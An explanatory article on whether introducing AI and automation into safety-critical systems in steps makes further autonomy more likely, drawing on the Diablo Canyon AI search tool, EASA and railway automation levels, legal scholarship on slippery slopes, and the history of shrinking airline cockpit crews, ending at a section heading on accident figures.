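# Incremental adoption of AI in safety-critical systems and the argument that each step enables the next

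## What does it mean to say that one use of AI will lead to the next?

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear plant, an airliner or a hospital ventilator, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Operators often introduce artificial intelligence (AI) into such systems in steps. They begin with software that looks things up or makes suggestions, and later they may give it more tasks or more authority, or check its work less. Critics of this practice often argue that people should resist a first step, even one acceptable in itself, because it makes a worse later step more likely. This slippery-slope argument is older than current AI. Engineers have been automating cockpits, trains and medical devices for decades, and that history offers some evidence of how often one step has led to another.

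### The search tool at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool (software that composes new text), at Diablo Canyon, the last nuclear power plant in California. The tool comes from Atomic Canyon, a start-up in nearby San Luis Obispo. *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (Nuclear News, 2024) reported that this was the first on-site deployment of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

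The software finds documents. PG&E vice president Maureen Zawalick estimated in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (April 2025) that the company spends about 15,000 hours a year searching its databases, records and procedures. Atomic Canyon downloaded some 53 million pages of public documents from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission and used a government supercomputer to build models that handle the industry's vocabulary. The models turn sentences into strings of numbers so that a search can match passages by meaning even when the wording differs. PG&E installed eight Nvidia processors inside the plant to run the software without a cloud connection, which keeps sensitive documents on site.

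The first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to open the tool to more employees in the third quarter of 2025 and to add the plant's own instructions and reports, which the software would search and summarise. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, considered the risk low because a worker whose search fails can go back to searching the old way. A wrong summary is harder to catch than a failed search because the worker gets no signal to look again. But as The Markup points out, a wrong summary would not change the text of the procedure itself.

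Tamara Kneese, who directs a programme on climate, technology and justice at the non-profit Data & Society, granted that AI could make document retrieval more efficient, but said, "I don't really trust that it would stop there." She added that PG&E's use of generative AI in a nuclear setting deserved more scrutiny.

Lauderdale said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now", and he expected that AI would not run nuclear plants "for a very long time". He also said that as trust in the product increased, the company planned to "pick other non-risky activities that will take off one-by-one". He accepted that applications which do introduce risk would need regulation.

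Most of the state legislators who commented approved of the plant's AI tool, but as a tool for search. State senator Scott Wiener, whose AI safety bill the governor had vetoed the year before, welcomed help with the plant's daily efficiency but urged great care over "broader AI decision-making". Heather Moreno, a county supervisor, called the tool "a good first step" because the plant would not use it for operations. Dawn Addis, who represents San Luis Obispo in the state assembly, was less satisfied. She had unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs, and wanted guardrails.

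The plant also has a standing safety committee. The CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, describes it as an independent three-member body that monitors PG&E's operation of the plant and makes recommendations. The committee first learned of the deal from the press. After two fact-finding visits, in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the use of AI at the plant "positive" and reported no safety concerns at that time. The finding deserves some weight because a committee representative met the workers involved, but it covers only the tool as it then stood, so it is compatible with Kneese's doubt.

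### Advice, supervision and autonomy

Neutron Enterprise is an advisory system, which means it gives information or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to a person. Zawalick compared it to a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". In supervised automation, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when two pilots monitor an autopilot holding an airliner's altitude. In autonomous operation, the system decides and acts without a person checking each decision in real time.

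Regulators and engineers use finer scales. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out one of the most detailed in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It sorts systems by authority, defined as the ability to make decisions without another party's approval. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers "teaming" between human and machine, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. Each level has two grades. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user. An unofficial guide to the framework, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives the example of a system that processes sensor data in the background. EASA provides its own examples for most of the higher levels.

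| EASA level | Who decides and who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software prepares information in the background, with no link to a decision | Processing of sensor data that no user sees directly |
| 1A | Software organises or extends information; a person decides and acts | A forecast of an aircraft's climb, on an air traffic controller's screen |
| 1B | Software supports the choice between options; a person decides and acts | A suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
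| 2A | Software carries out actions and may decide; a person can check and override all of it | An automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Software takes some decisions itself and trades tasks with a person in real time | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Software decides and acts; a person can step in for safety, after an alert | An operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one flight after an alarm |
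| 3B | Software decides and acts with no person involved | A drone that has lost its control link and carries on alone |

Level 1 corresponds to advisory systems and Level 2 to supervised automation. Both grades of Level 3 count here as autonomous operation, because an overseer who waits for an alarm does not check each decision. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), however, reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, which is much more than flying a route unattended. A search tool such as Neutron Enterprise would be Level 1A in a cockpit, because it finds and condenses information but does not propose a course of action.

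Railways classify automation by Grades of Automation (GoA). Bull's *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* distinguishes the grades by who starts the train, who drives and stops it, who closes the doors and who takes charge when something goes wrong. At GoA1 a driver does all of this, and automatic equipment protects against errors such as passing a stop signal. London's Piccadilly line was still at GoA1 in 2021, by which time the city had shelved, for lack of money, the new signalling that would have made more automation possible. At GoA2 the train drives and stops itself. The Victoria line has worked this way since 1968, and according to Londonist the person in the cab still decided when the train left, worked the doors and took over if anything went wrong. GoA3 removes the driver but keeps an attendant on board, as on London's Docklands Light Railway. GoA4 needs no staff on the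 train. Paris Metro Line 1 runs at this grade and, according to NRI Digital, ran manned trains before it switched to driverless ones.

People use "driverless" for at least three of these grades. Londonist applies it to the Victoria line, where every train has an operator in the cab. The British government's 2021 funding agreement for London's transport authority, which Bull quotes, applies it to GoA3. Many passengers presumably picture a train with no staff aboard. Two people who both forecast driverless trains can therefore expect quite different things, and talk of AI "running" a power plant can cause the same confusion.

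The levels on a numbered scale describe states that a system could be in, and they do not show that systems move through them in order. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a 2014 summary of the six levels in the best-known scale for cars, states that they "imply no particular order of market introduction". SAE International (2021) kept the principle that the standard should be descriptive rather than normative. London's railways show that systems need not move up one level at a time. The Docklands Light Railway opened with attendants and had no earlier period with drivers. The Victoria line has spent more than half a century at GoA2, an example of a plateau, meaning a long stay at one level while a higher one is technically possible.

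EASA says its three main levels reflect the "staged approach" that most of the industry is planning: assistance first, then teaming, then more autonomy for the machine. The 2023 roadmap dates these stages for airliners and air traffic control, with assistance from 2023 to 2025, teaming from 2025 to 2035, and advanced automation from 2035 to 2050. EASA calls the 2035 date for teaming a prediction drawn from industry forecasts, "not a formal target". It also notes that parts of the industry, especially drone makers, are pushing to reach the last stage sooner. The agency's guidance has kept up with the plan and now includes a draft for Level 3 (EASA, 2026). All of this is good evidence of what manufacturers intend, but weak evidence that using Level 1 systems leads to Level 2 systems, because cheaper computing and better models could produce both.

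The scales also do not capture some of the steps that critics worry about, where a step means more tasks, more authority or less human checking. EASA assigns each system one level, according to the highest capability it offers, and that level stays the same however people come to use the system. A pilot who checks every suggested radio frequency in the first month and none in the twelfth is still using a Level 1B system. When PG&E adds the plant's own procedures to Neutron Enterprise, the tool gains tasks but stays at the equivalent of Level 1A.

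### Prediction, causation and evaluation

The statement that one use of AI will lead to the next can combine a prediction that wider autonomy will follow, a causal claim that the first step helps bring it about, and a judgment that the result would be bad. A slippery-slope argument needs all three, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Whether the prediction is right depends on what "wider" means. In the most modest sense, PG&E had already confirmed it when Kneese spoke, because its schedule put internal documents and more users next. In the most ambitious sense, an AI system would one day control the reactor, which Lauderdale said was very far off. The interesting cases fall between these. In November 2024 Zawalick told Utility Dive that the search tool previewed a much wider range of uses at the plant, including maintenance, operations, design and engineering. Lauderdale spoke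 of tools for building new plants, and Atomic Canyon has since launched a product for the whole industry, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A forecast with no end point is almost certain to come true and is of little use to a regulator. To be worth testing, a forecast has to specify which tasks AI will perform, with how much authority, and by when.

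Causation requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that a harmful later step has a 60 per cent chance of happening if a plant adopts a search tool, and a 55 per cent chance if it refuses. The tool then accounts for five percentage points of the risk, and refusing it would achieve little. If the chance without the tool were only 10 per cent, the tool would account for fifty points. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the case for resisting the first step is ten times as strong in the second. In general, the expected harm to hold against a first step is

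(p₁ − p₀) × H

where p₁ is the probability of the later step if people take the first one, p₀ is its probability if they do not, and H is the harm the later step would do. People can then weigh the result against the benefit of the first step itself. The difference can also be negative. A disappointing search tool might make a plant's managers more cautious about the next proposal, and the first step would then protect against the later one.

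There are reasons to think the difference was positive at Diablo Canyon. Lauderdale planned to add tasks only as trust in the product grew, and he wanted the installation to be a proof of concept for other nuclear companies. But other firms were also trying to bring AI into the industry, and Atomic Canyon was already in talks with other facilities. If PG&E had refused, a competitor or another plant might have taken the same step a little later. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the size of the difference is a matter of judgment.

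Whether a later step would be good or bad is a separate question, which can't be settled by showing that autonomy has spread. A later step might cause deaths or job losses, or make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. It might also save lives, if the machine errs less often than the people it replaces. Addis raised safety, oversight and employment together, but a step could improve one and worsen another.

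Supporters of automation frequently accept the prediction and the causal claim, and often state them more openly than critics do. At Diablo Canyon, the vendor explained how one task would lead to another, while Kneese said only that she did not trust the process to stop. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* quotes Lauderdale on the day of the launch as saying "we're just scratching the surface." In aviation, the companies behind EASA's forecasts plan each stage as preparation for the next. These supporters reject the evaluation. Lauderdale told Utility Dive that he saw "a path to safely use AI to help the entire nuclear industry", and on that view a search tool should lead to more AI.

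Lauderdale's confidence assumes that somebody will examine each new task as carefully as the first and reject the unsafe ones. He expected the industry's habitual caution to act as a "natural buffer". Wiener thought the government needed more capacity to set standards. A report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored in October 2024 looked for gaps in the commission's rules on AI and found no practical outside standards that could help fill them. Atomic Canyon was briefing the commission voluntarily. Lauderdale can be right about where the first step leads, and right to welcome it, if each new task is checked carefully. But if the checks weaken as tasks accumulate, a series of small, reasonable additions could end with a use that nobody would have approved at the outset.

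## How could one step make the next more likely, or less likely?

Legal scholars have described in some detail how reasonable decisions can lead to an unwelcome one, mostly in the context of laws and court rulings. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) uses "slippery slope" for any case where a decision A, which someone may find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about a decision B, which that person opposes. B need not be a larger version of A, and different people may choose A and B.

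Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, studies the specific ways one decision can lead to another on a "slippery slope". He lists six ways a register of gun owners might make confiscation more likely, and finds only two of them fairly plausible. He wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and said only that much of the analysis may also apply to administrative decisions. Companies and safety regulators work under different pressures, so a mechanism that is plausible in a legislature may be weak for them, or the reverse.

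### A cheaper next step

Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Under plan A, the police reuse the tapes every day and don't use face recognition. Under plan B, they keep the tapes permanently and add face recognition. He supposes that 20 per cent of voters oppose all cameras, 20 per cent want A but not B, and 60 per cent want B but would settle for A. He also supposes that 30 per cent of those who like cameras think they are too expensive.

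If the city votes at the outset, B fails with 42 per cent and A passes with 56 per cent. A few years later, the city has already paid for the cameras, so the objection about cost has gone and B passes with 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted only A have helped to bring about B, the result they liked least.

Spending on one automation project often makes the next one cheaper. PG&E has already installed processors inside Diablo Canyon, so a second AI tool that can run on them should cost less than the first. In a longer draft of the article, Volokh points out that running a modest pilot scheme also teaches people how to run a larger one, which makes the larger one less risky and easier to support. He suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a proposal would supply, and what these would make cheaper or easier.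 With an advisory system, the information may matter most. A log of what the software recommended and what the operators then did can help engineers build a system that acts by itself and persuade a regulator that it is safe.

The camera vote is an example of a wider pattern in which some people like a compromise less than either extreme. If 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want A and 30 per cent want B, and everyone's second choice is the option nearest to their first, A is stable, because the middle group can join B's supporters to adopt A and then join the opponents of cameras to block B. A becomes unstable when enough people think that a city with cameras might as well make full use of them. Supervised automation can be unstable for the same reason, because the operator pays for both a machine and a person to watch it. A railway manager who would have been content to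 keep drivers and buy no new equipment may prefer to remove the drivers once the equipment is installed.

### Changed attitudes

A can also change what people think of B. Few people have time to study every policy, so many take a rule's existence as evidence that it is sound. Volokh conjectures, in what he calls unproven claims, that this happens most where people have no strong views, where they trust the institution that made the decision, and where the subject seems to call for experts. Nuclear and aviation safety fit that description quite well.

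Whether one step makes the next more likely depends largely on the lesson people draw from it. A city that photographs drivers who run red lights may have endorsed only the principle that cameras can record people who are breaking a traffic law. Years later, people may remember the city as having accepted that the government can record anything that happens in public. Similarly, a decision to let software search a nuclear plant's documents could be remembered as a decision that AI is safe in nuclear plants.

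A first step also changes which options look moderate. Volokh describes an experiment in which people compared a basic camera with a mid-priced one, and half judged the mid-priced one the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, people preferred the mid-priced camera to the basic one by more than two and a half to one. A hospital that uses no software may see software that only gives advice as the moderate choice and a machine that acts under supervision as the extreme one. Once the advisory software is routine, the supervised machine becomes the moderate choice, between advisory software and full autonomy.

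People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If a hospital introduces a warning tool in the same year that it hires more nurses, and deaths fall, people may credit the tool for an improvement that the nurses caused. Volokh advises opponents of B to bargain for a sound evaluation while A is still under debate, because they have more leverage then than they will later.

### Small changes and equal treatment

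Some steps are adopted because few people pay attention to them. Voters, legislators and journalists have limited attention and focus on large or novel changes. Volokh observes that reporters who covered the start of a sequence are less likely to cover the sixth or seventh step. People also tend to defer to experts and officials on small matters, and those who object risk looking petty. A series of small changes can therefore meet less resistance than the same change made at once, although Volokh accepts that the series sometimes meets more.

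This mechanism applies well to software because suppliers change it often and in small steps. Diablo Canyon's safety committee made two fact-finding visits about the plant's first generative AI tool. It might not do the same for the tool's eighth update, even if the eight updates together amounted to a bigger change than the original installation.

The demand to treat like cases alike works differently, because people do look closely at where the line is drawn and object to it. Volokh's example is a scheme that gives parents vouchers for secular private schools only. Some voters would prefer no vouchers at all, but think excluding religious schools is worse than including them. In his hypothetical, change needs 55 per cent support, and vouchers for all private schools would fail at the outset with 50 per cent. Vouchers for secular schools pass with 60 per cent. The extension to religious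 schools then also passes with 60 per cent, because voters who dislike unequal treatment switch sides.

A manufacturer could make the same complaint to a regulator. If the regulator allows one company's pump to adjust the dose of one drug without a nurse's approval, a rival will ask why its own pump can't do the same for a similar drug. The regulator may have good reasons for the distinction, but it has to keep defending them. Some approval systems are already based on comparing new devices with earlier ones.

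Volokh adds that a first step can shift political power. In one example, the public opposes a ban on handguns by 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, and half the population owns guns. A law that makes guns harder to buy gradually cuts the share of owners to 40 per cent. Opposition to the ban falls to 47 per cent, though neither owners nor non-owners have changed their views. Similarly, a workforce that shrinks with each round of automation could become too weak to resist the next, while the suppliers of the equipment grow. Even without a real shift in power, a visible win can persuade undecided politicians that the winning side is strong. Automation can also affect the next step by eroding the vigilance and skill of people who rely on a machine, which has no close parallel in legislation.

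### How arguments and rules drift

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman focus on the reasons people give for their decisions. People justify a decision with a rule, and the rule with a theory of its purpose. The theory rests on broad assumptions that a profession or community shares. On this account, a slippery-slope argument is a forecast of which reasons people will accept in future, and making it well requires knowing how those people argue.

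The simplest kind of drift comes from vague words. Suppose every case is scored from 1, where some action is clearly right, to 0, where it is clearly wrong, and officials treat two cases as similar if their scores differ by less than 0.1. They approve a case at 0.95. They approve the next, at 0.90, because it resembles the last one, then one at 0.85, and so on down to a case at 0.10, which is not similar to the one at 0.95 and which they would have refused if it had come first. The direction of the slide depends on the starting point, so officials who began by refusing cases at the bottom of the scale could end up refusing cases at the top.

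A safety rule can drift through a series of small changes. For example, a regulator might require "adequate time" for an operator to review an automatic action before it takes effect. If it accepts 60 seconds in the first approval and then treats each cut of five seconds as immaterial, twelve cuts will leave the operator no time to review the action.

Two decisions can also combine into a result that hardly anyone would have chosen. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a population split into groups of 49, 49 and 2 per cent, each ranking three options differently: the present system, generous welfare, and generous welfare with tighter immigration controls. Generous welfare beats the present system by 51 to 49. Adding tighter controls then wins by the same margin, even though 98 per cent of the population prefers the original system to this final result.

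Something similar could happen in a hospital without any vote. One committee allows software to recommend doses, on the understanding that nurses will decide. Another committee, worried about inconsistent care, requires nurses to follow the recommended dose unless they write down a reason. Each decision is defensible, but together they come close to letting the software set the dose, which neither committee considered.

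Drift can also start from kindness. A judge who makes an exception for a sympathetic defendant gives the next judge a precedent, which makes each exception easier to make than the last. The same could happen to a regulator that lets a remote hospital use a machine unsupervised because no specialist lives nearby. The next hospital to apply may have a weaker case, such as a specialist who visits once a week.

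In the remaining process Rizzo and Whitman describe, the side effects of one step create a reason to take the next. Once taxpayers fund everyone's health care, they have a financial reason to regulate how other people eat. In a control room, an advisory system that raises too many alarms creates demand for a second system to filter them, and the filter makes decisions that no operator sees.

Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage when decision-makers hold conflicting theories, when a shared theory is vague, when a clear theory is hard to apply for lack of data, and when a profession's basic assumptions permit many new theories. A standard of "appropriate human oversight" is at risk for several of these reasons. Engineers, lawyers and operators may understand it differently, and even if they agree on its meaning, they may be unable to measure whether an operator meets it.

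### Steps that block the next one

A first success can also make a second less likely. Schraub (2013), in *Sticky Slopes on the California Law Review Website*, uses the term "sticky slope" for a social movement's victory that blocks its further goals. He writes mainly about the law on minority rights, and describes courts that reduce a group's legal protection as its political power grows, opponents who mobilise after a defeat, arguments that come to serve the other side, and a public that tires of a problem after many attempts to solve it.

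Most of this also applies to automation. One well-publicised error by an advisory tool could lead workers who had barely noticed it to organise against anything more ambitious. A hospital that has spent years on a disappointing system may be unwilling to try its successor. Volokh makes the related point that a failed pilot scheme leaves voters more sceptical of a larger programme. If a supplier wins approval for an advisory tool by stressing that a person makes every decision, critics can quote that argument when the supplier proposes to remove the person.

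The first step may also satisfy the demand that would have produced the second. Volokh mentions this as a common argument for compromise, since an angry public may insist on a drastic measure if legislators refuse a modest one. In engineering, the first step can reduce the benefit left for the second. Suppose that a type of accident happens 100 times a year and a warning system prevents 80 of them. Automatic control can then prevent at most 20 more, and its makers must justify its full cost by those 20.

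A sticky-slope argument, which claims that one step makes the next less likely, needs as much support as a slippery-slope argument. Schraub warns that legal decision-makers sometimes use sticky-slope arguments to hide their real reasons. A company that wants approval for an advisory tool has an interest in saying that the tool will be enough.

### How much a first step changes the odds

Since the same step can set off mechanisms of both kinds, what matters is their net effect. This is the difference p₁ − p₀ from the Diablo Canyon example, which in terms of A and B is

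P(B given A) − P(B given not A)

As before, one multiplies it by the cost of B and weighs the result against the benefit of A.

In an invented example, step A brings a benefit of 10, step B would do harm of 100, and B has a 0.20 chance of happening even if people refuse A. If A raises that chance to 0.30, it adds expected harm of 0.10 × 100 = 10, which cancels its benefit. If A raises the chance only to 0.25, the added harm is 5, and A is worth taking. If A is a sticky first step that lowers the chance to 0.15, it prevents expected harm of 5 in addition to its own benefit of 10.

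One easy mistake is to attribute the whole probability of B to A. A critic who multiplied 0.30 by 100 would weigh an expected harm of 30 against a benefit of 10 and reject A in all of these cases where the probability reaches 0.30, although most of that risk already existed. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by dismissing B as unlikely. If the harm from B were 10,000 instead of 100, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in its probability would be enough to cancel the benefit of A. Nobody can estimate such a small difference with any confidence, which is one reason people who agree about a tool may still disagree about installing it in a nuclear plant.

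Long chains call for another calculation. Suppose that four further steps separate A from B, and that each has a 0.7 chance of following if the one before it has happened. Every step looks likely, but the chance of reaching the end by this path is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

A series of plausible steps can lead to an improbable outcome. If each of four steps has a 0.7 chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.24. If each success makes the next easier, so that the chances are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 0.48. Even 0.24 may be too high a risk. Suppose the first step, A, has a benefit of 10 and the final outcome, B, does harm of 100. If refusing A would rule out B, and the steps in between bring no benefits, taking A has an expected harm of 24, which outweighs its benefit. If B would still have a 0.20 chance of happening some other way after A is refused, taking A adds only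 0.04 to the chance of B. The expected harm is then 4, and A is worth taking.

### Is the argument a fallacy, and can people draw the line later?

Walton (1992) notes that many textbooks on reasoning treat the slippery-slope argument as a fallacy. He holds that people sometimes misuse it, but that it can sometimes reasonably shift the burden of proof to the person who proposes the first step. The textbooks are right when the argument assumes that the first step makes a later one inevitable, but not when it gives reasons to think that the first step makes a later one more likely, since that is an ordinary prediction and can be well or badly supported.

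Experiments suggest that people who accept slippery slope arguments are responding to something real. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, attribute this to how people redraw categories, since people more readily put the beginning and end of a slope in the same category when the two are more alike. This concerns how individuals judge arguments and classify things, and doesn't show how often one decision by a regulator leads to the next. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, also find only a few lines of empirical work on the psychology of slippery slope thinking.

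LaFollette raises a more practical objection in *Living on a Slippery Slope*. He thinks it is prudent to avoid slippery slope arguments in moral and political debate because they tend to be vague, they sway people even when the details are missing, and another argument can usually make the same point. Volokh partly agrees. He thinks a bare warning about a slippery slope deserves its bad reputation, and that the remedy is to name the mechanism by which one step would lead to the next. By that standard, Tamara Kneese's doubt about Diablo Canyon is a reason to ask further questions, while Trey Lauderdale's plan to add tasks as trust grows comes closer to a full argument.

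Supporters of a first step often reply, as Wilbren van der Burg did in a passage Volokh quotes, that if we can stop now, we will also be able to stop when it becomes necessary. Volokh answers that the word "we" covers different people. Those who want the first step without the next may draw a clear line between the two, but others will decide about the next step, so what matters is where they are likely to draw the line. Rizzo and Whitman add that the first step may have changed what these later decision-makers stand to gain or lose, leaving them free to refuse but with more to lose by refusing.

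The reply is strongest where the same body will judge each step afresh, by the same standards, and can reject it. If nobody in particular is responsible for the later decision, as when operators gradually stop checking a machine's suggestions, the reply is at its weakest.

People can also make a limit easier to maintain. A precise rule, such as a requirement that a licensed operator confirm every change in a reactor's power, is hard to loosen case by case. Rizzo and Whitman warn that people may then push to change the rule itself, since any exact limit looks arbitrary in borderline cases. Someone will ask, for example, why a tiny change in power needs confirmation. A limit with an obvious purpose may last longer, if people agree on the purpose.

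The choice of equipment can also make the next step less likely. Volokh suggests that a city worried about face recognition could buy cameras that do not work with it. A plant could install advisory software with no connection to its controls, so that letting the software act automatically would require new wiring and a new budget. Such barriers may help supporters of the first step as much as opponents of the next, because people who no longer fear the next step have less reason to oppose the first.

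Rizzo and Whitman also consider the objection that B may look good to the people who eventually choose it, and that today's critics have no right to overrule them. This objection is serious for automation, because a feared step can turn out to save lives. But B may also look good only because of what A has changed, for instance if a hospital has dismissed the staff who could do the work without the machine.

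### Sorting the cases and testing for cause

Past automation offers some evidence about these probabilities, and individual cases end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happened | How it bears on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | The system moved from advice to supervised automation, or from there to autonomous operation | Fits the prediction, but may have had another cause |
| Stopped | The system reached a plateau | Lowers the estimate of P(B given A) |
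| Reversed | Operators or regulators took authority back from the system or withdrew it | Lowers the same estimate, and may show a first step rousing resistance |
| Began at a higher level | The operator introduced supervised or autonomous operation with no advisory stage | Raises the estimate of P(B given not A) |

London's Victoria line has stayed at the same grade of automation since 1968, so it counts as a system that stopped. The Docklands Light Railway, which never had drivers, began at a higher level. A system can advance on one task and stop on another, so the comparison has to specify the task and the period. "Stopped" is also provisional, since a system can still advance after fifty years at the same level. People who collect examples from memory will probably find too many advances, because removing a train's driver makes news, unlike keeping one.

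Even a long list of advances would not show that earlier steps caused later ones. Volokh gives the example of gun confiscation, which followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. He thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but concedes that nobody can be sure it was a cause. He also describes the opposite error, in which people tend to assume that powerful social forces made a later step unavoidable once it has happened, when an earlier decision may have been decisive.

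In automation, the most obvious alternative explanation is that a shared cause, such as cheaper computing, drives each step. If that fully explains the move to autonomous systems, organisations that never used the advisory version should adopt them at about the same time as similar organisations that did, whereas if using the advisory version makes autonomy more likely, its users should move sooner or further.

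Suppose that 12 of 40 hospitals with an advisory system later let a machine act by itself, compared with 8 of 40 hospitals without one. The advisory system appears to raise the rate from 20% to 30%, but some of that gap may arise because managers who like technology will buy both systems. The comparison is more convincing if the hospitals without the advisory system lacked it for an unrelated reason, such as a supplier's bankruptcy. A shortage of money is less useful because it can also affect later steps. For example, the lack of funds that kept London's Piccadilly line from getting new signalling would also have held back any later step.

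When comparisons are impossible, documents can provide evidence of whether one step enabled the next. An application to approve an autonomous system may show that the system relies on an earlier advisory system's safety record, equipment, data or approval. Each of these is a possible mechanism, and one can ask whether the application could have succeeded without it. A published plan is weaker evidence, even if it lists the two systems in order, because a company that always meant to build the second may have seen the first as essential or only as a convenient first product. What the company did when the first system failed, or when a regulator refused it, helps show which was true. If the company gave up on the second system, the first was probably essential, and if it reached the second by another route, the first was not.

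## Did automation reduce airline crews one member at a time?

Airliners on long ocean routes in the 1940s often had a cockpit crew of five: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airliners designed since the early 1980s need two pilots, and carry more only on long flights so that the pilots can take turns resting.

Airlines dropped the radio operator first. Long-distance radio had relied on Morse code, which took a specialist to send and read. Once voice radio became reliable enough, pilots could speak to the ground themselves, and most airlines eliminated the position in the years after the Second World War. The navigator followed in the 1960s and early 1970s. Airlines fitted Doppler radar, which measures an aircraft's speed over the ground, and then inertial navigation, which works out position from the aircraft's accelerations, so pilots no longer needed a colleague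 to fix their position by the stars. The flight engineer, who ran the engines, fuel, electrical and pressurisation systems from a separate panel, lasted longest. In the 1980s manufacturers automated much of that work and moved the remaining controls and warnings to the pilots' panels.

Crews on ocean flights did shrink roughly one member at a time, but automation explains the loss of the navigator and the flight engineer better than the loss of the radio operator. Voice radio still needed a person to operate it, but it made the job easy enough for a pilot to do while flying.

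### Crews that grew as well as shrank

The pattern was less regular on domestic flights in the United States. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traced the number of pilots and flight engineers over half a century, during which the number fell but also rose several times.

| Year | Change in the United States | Pilots and engineers in the cockpit |
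|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Federal rules require a copilot on larger airliners, but few are large enough | Mostly one |
| 1933 | The Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2 enter service | Two |
| 1935 | Pan American makes a flight engineer part of the crew on its flying boats | At least three on those aircraft |
| After 1945 | Airlines convert wartime transports, on which the military had carried an engineer | Two |
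| 1948 | Regulators require an engineer on aircraft above 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes) at takeoff | Three on large aircraft |
| 1965 | Regulators replace the weight limit with a test of workload and certify the DC-9 | Two on the DC-9 |
| 1970 | Arbitrators put a third crew member on United's Boeing 737s | Three at United |
| 1979 | A presidential board settles a strike at the airline Wien by accepting two | Two on the 737 at most airlines |

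The 1948 increase followed a series of accidents to four-engined aircraft. Pilots and engineers argued that heavier traffic, more complex aircraft, constant radio communication and harder navigation required a third person. Most manufacturers disagreed, and the airlines pointed out that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer to repair the aircraft at remote airfields. The regulators sided with the pilots. Their weight limit later required three people in the cockpits of the first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8.

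In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, dropped the 80,000-pound limit after 17 years. Manufacturers then had to show that their proposed crew could handle the workload, so they could win approval for a smaller crew by giving the crew less to do. Rizzo and Whitman warn that an exact limit invites pressure to change the rule itself.

The Boeing 737 helps separate the effect of equipment from the effect of bargaining, because airlines flew the same aircraft with crews of different sizes. The FAA certified it for two people in 1967. Pilots at United wanted three, and after a long evaluation federal arbitrators concluded that two should be possible eventually but that a third would add safety while the aircraft was new. Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted three as well. Another arbitrator let Aloha fly with two, citing its light traffic and fair weather.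 Frontier's pilots gave up the third crew member in 1976, and Wien's pilots went on strike over the issue in 1977. Freeze gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), and writes that Boeing itself required three people on the first 737s. In either account, the aircraft's automation did not determine how many people flew it.

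### The dispute over the DC-9-80

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the McDonnell Douglas DC-9, for two pilots. Earlier DC-9s had flown with two since the 1960s, so ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted to add an engineer, not keep one. The decision also mattered for three aircraft still in development, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981 and gave it 120 days. Its chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA. Fred Drinkwater was head of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was an Air Force general. They held ten days of public hearings, observed flights from the cockpit, and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the outcome. In 1980, jets with two-person crews already made up about 24 per cent of the scheduled US airline fleet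 and flew 42 per cent of its passenger departures.

Most advocates of a third crew member argued that the extra person added a margin of safety in situations that were hard to predict but happened often, not that two-person aircraft were unsafe. They said that two pilots could have no attention to spare, and that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted and sometimes added work. A third person could also watch for other aircraft and help if a pilot collapsed. ALPA conceded that the third person might one day become unnecessary.

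Manufacturers, airlines and some other pilots' associations replied that reliable automation had already removed the engineer's work. They argued that an engineer with little to do would get bored and distract the pilots, and that two people checked each other more closely than three did. They also said that if a crew member suddenly fell ill, either pilot could reach every control in an aircraft built for two, while losing the engineer in an aircraft built for three would force a pilot to leave the seat and set up the engineer's panel.

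The two sides also disagreed about the tests. The DC-9-80 had a new digital guidance system, and the FAA judged that ten of the changes from the previous model reduced the pilots' workload. Douglas and FAA pilots flew the aircraft on typical airline routes, with simulated failures, and rated the workload. Douglas also counted the tasks and timed each one. ALPA objected that these methods missed mental effort, that test pilots were unlike ordinary airline pilots, and that nobody had compared two-person and three-person crews in a full simulator. McLucas and colleagues agreed that the methods had shortcomings but found no accepted way to measure mental workload. They doubted that a simulator trial could isolate the effect of crew size, because training, procedures and personality vary too much between crews.

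### What the accident figures could settle

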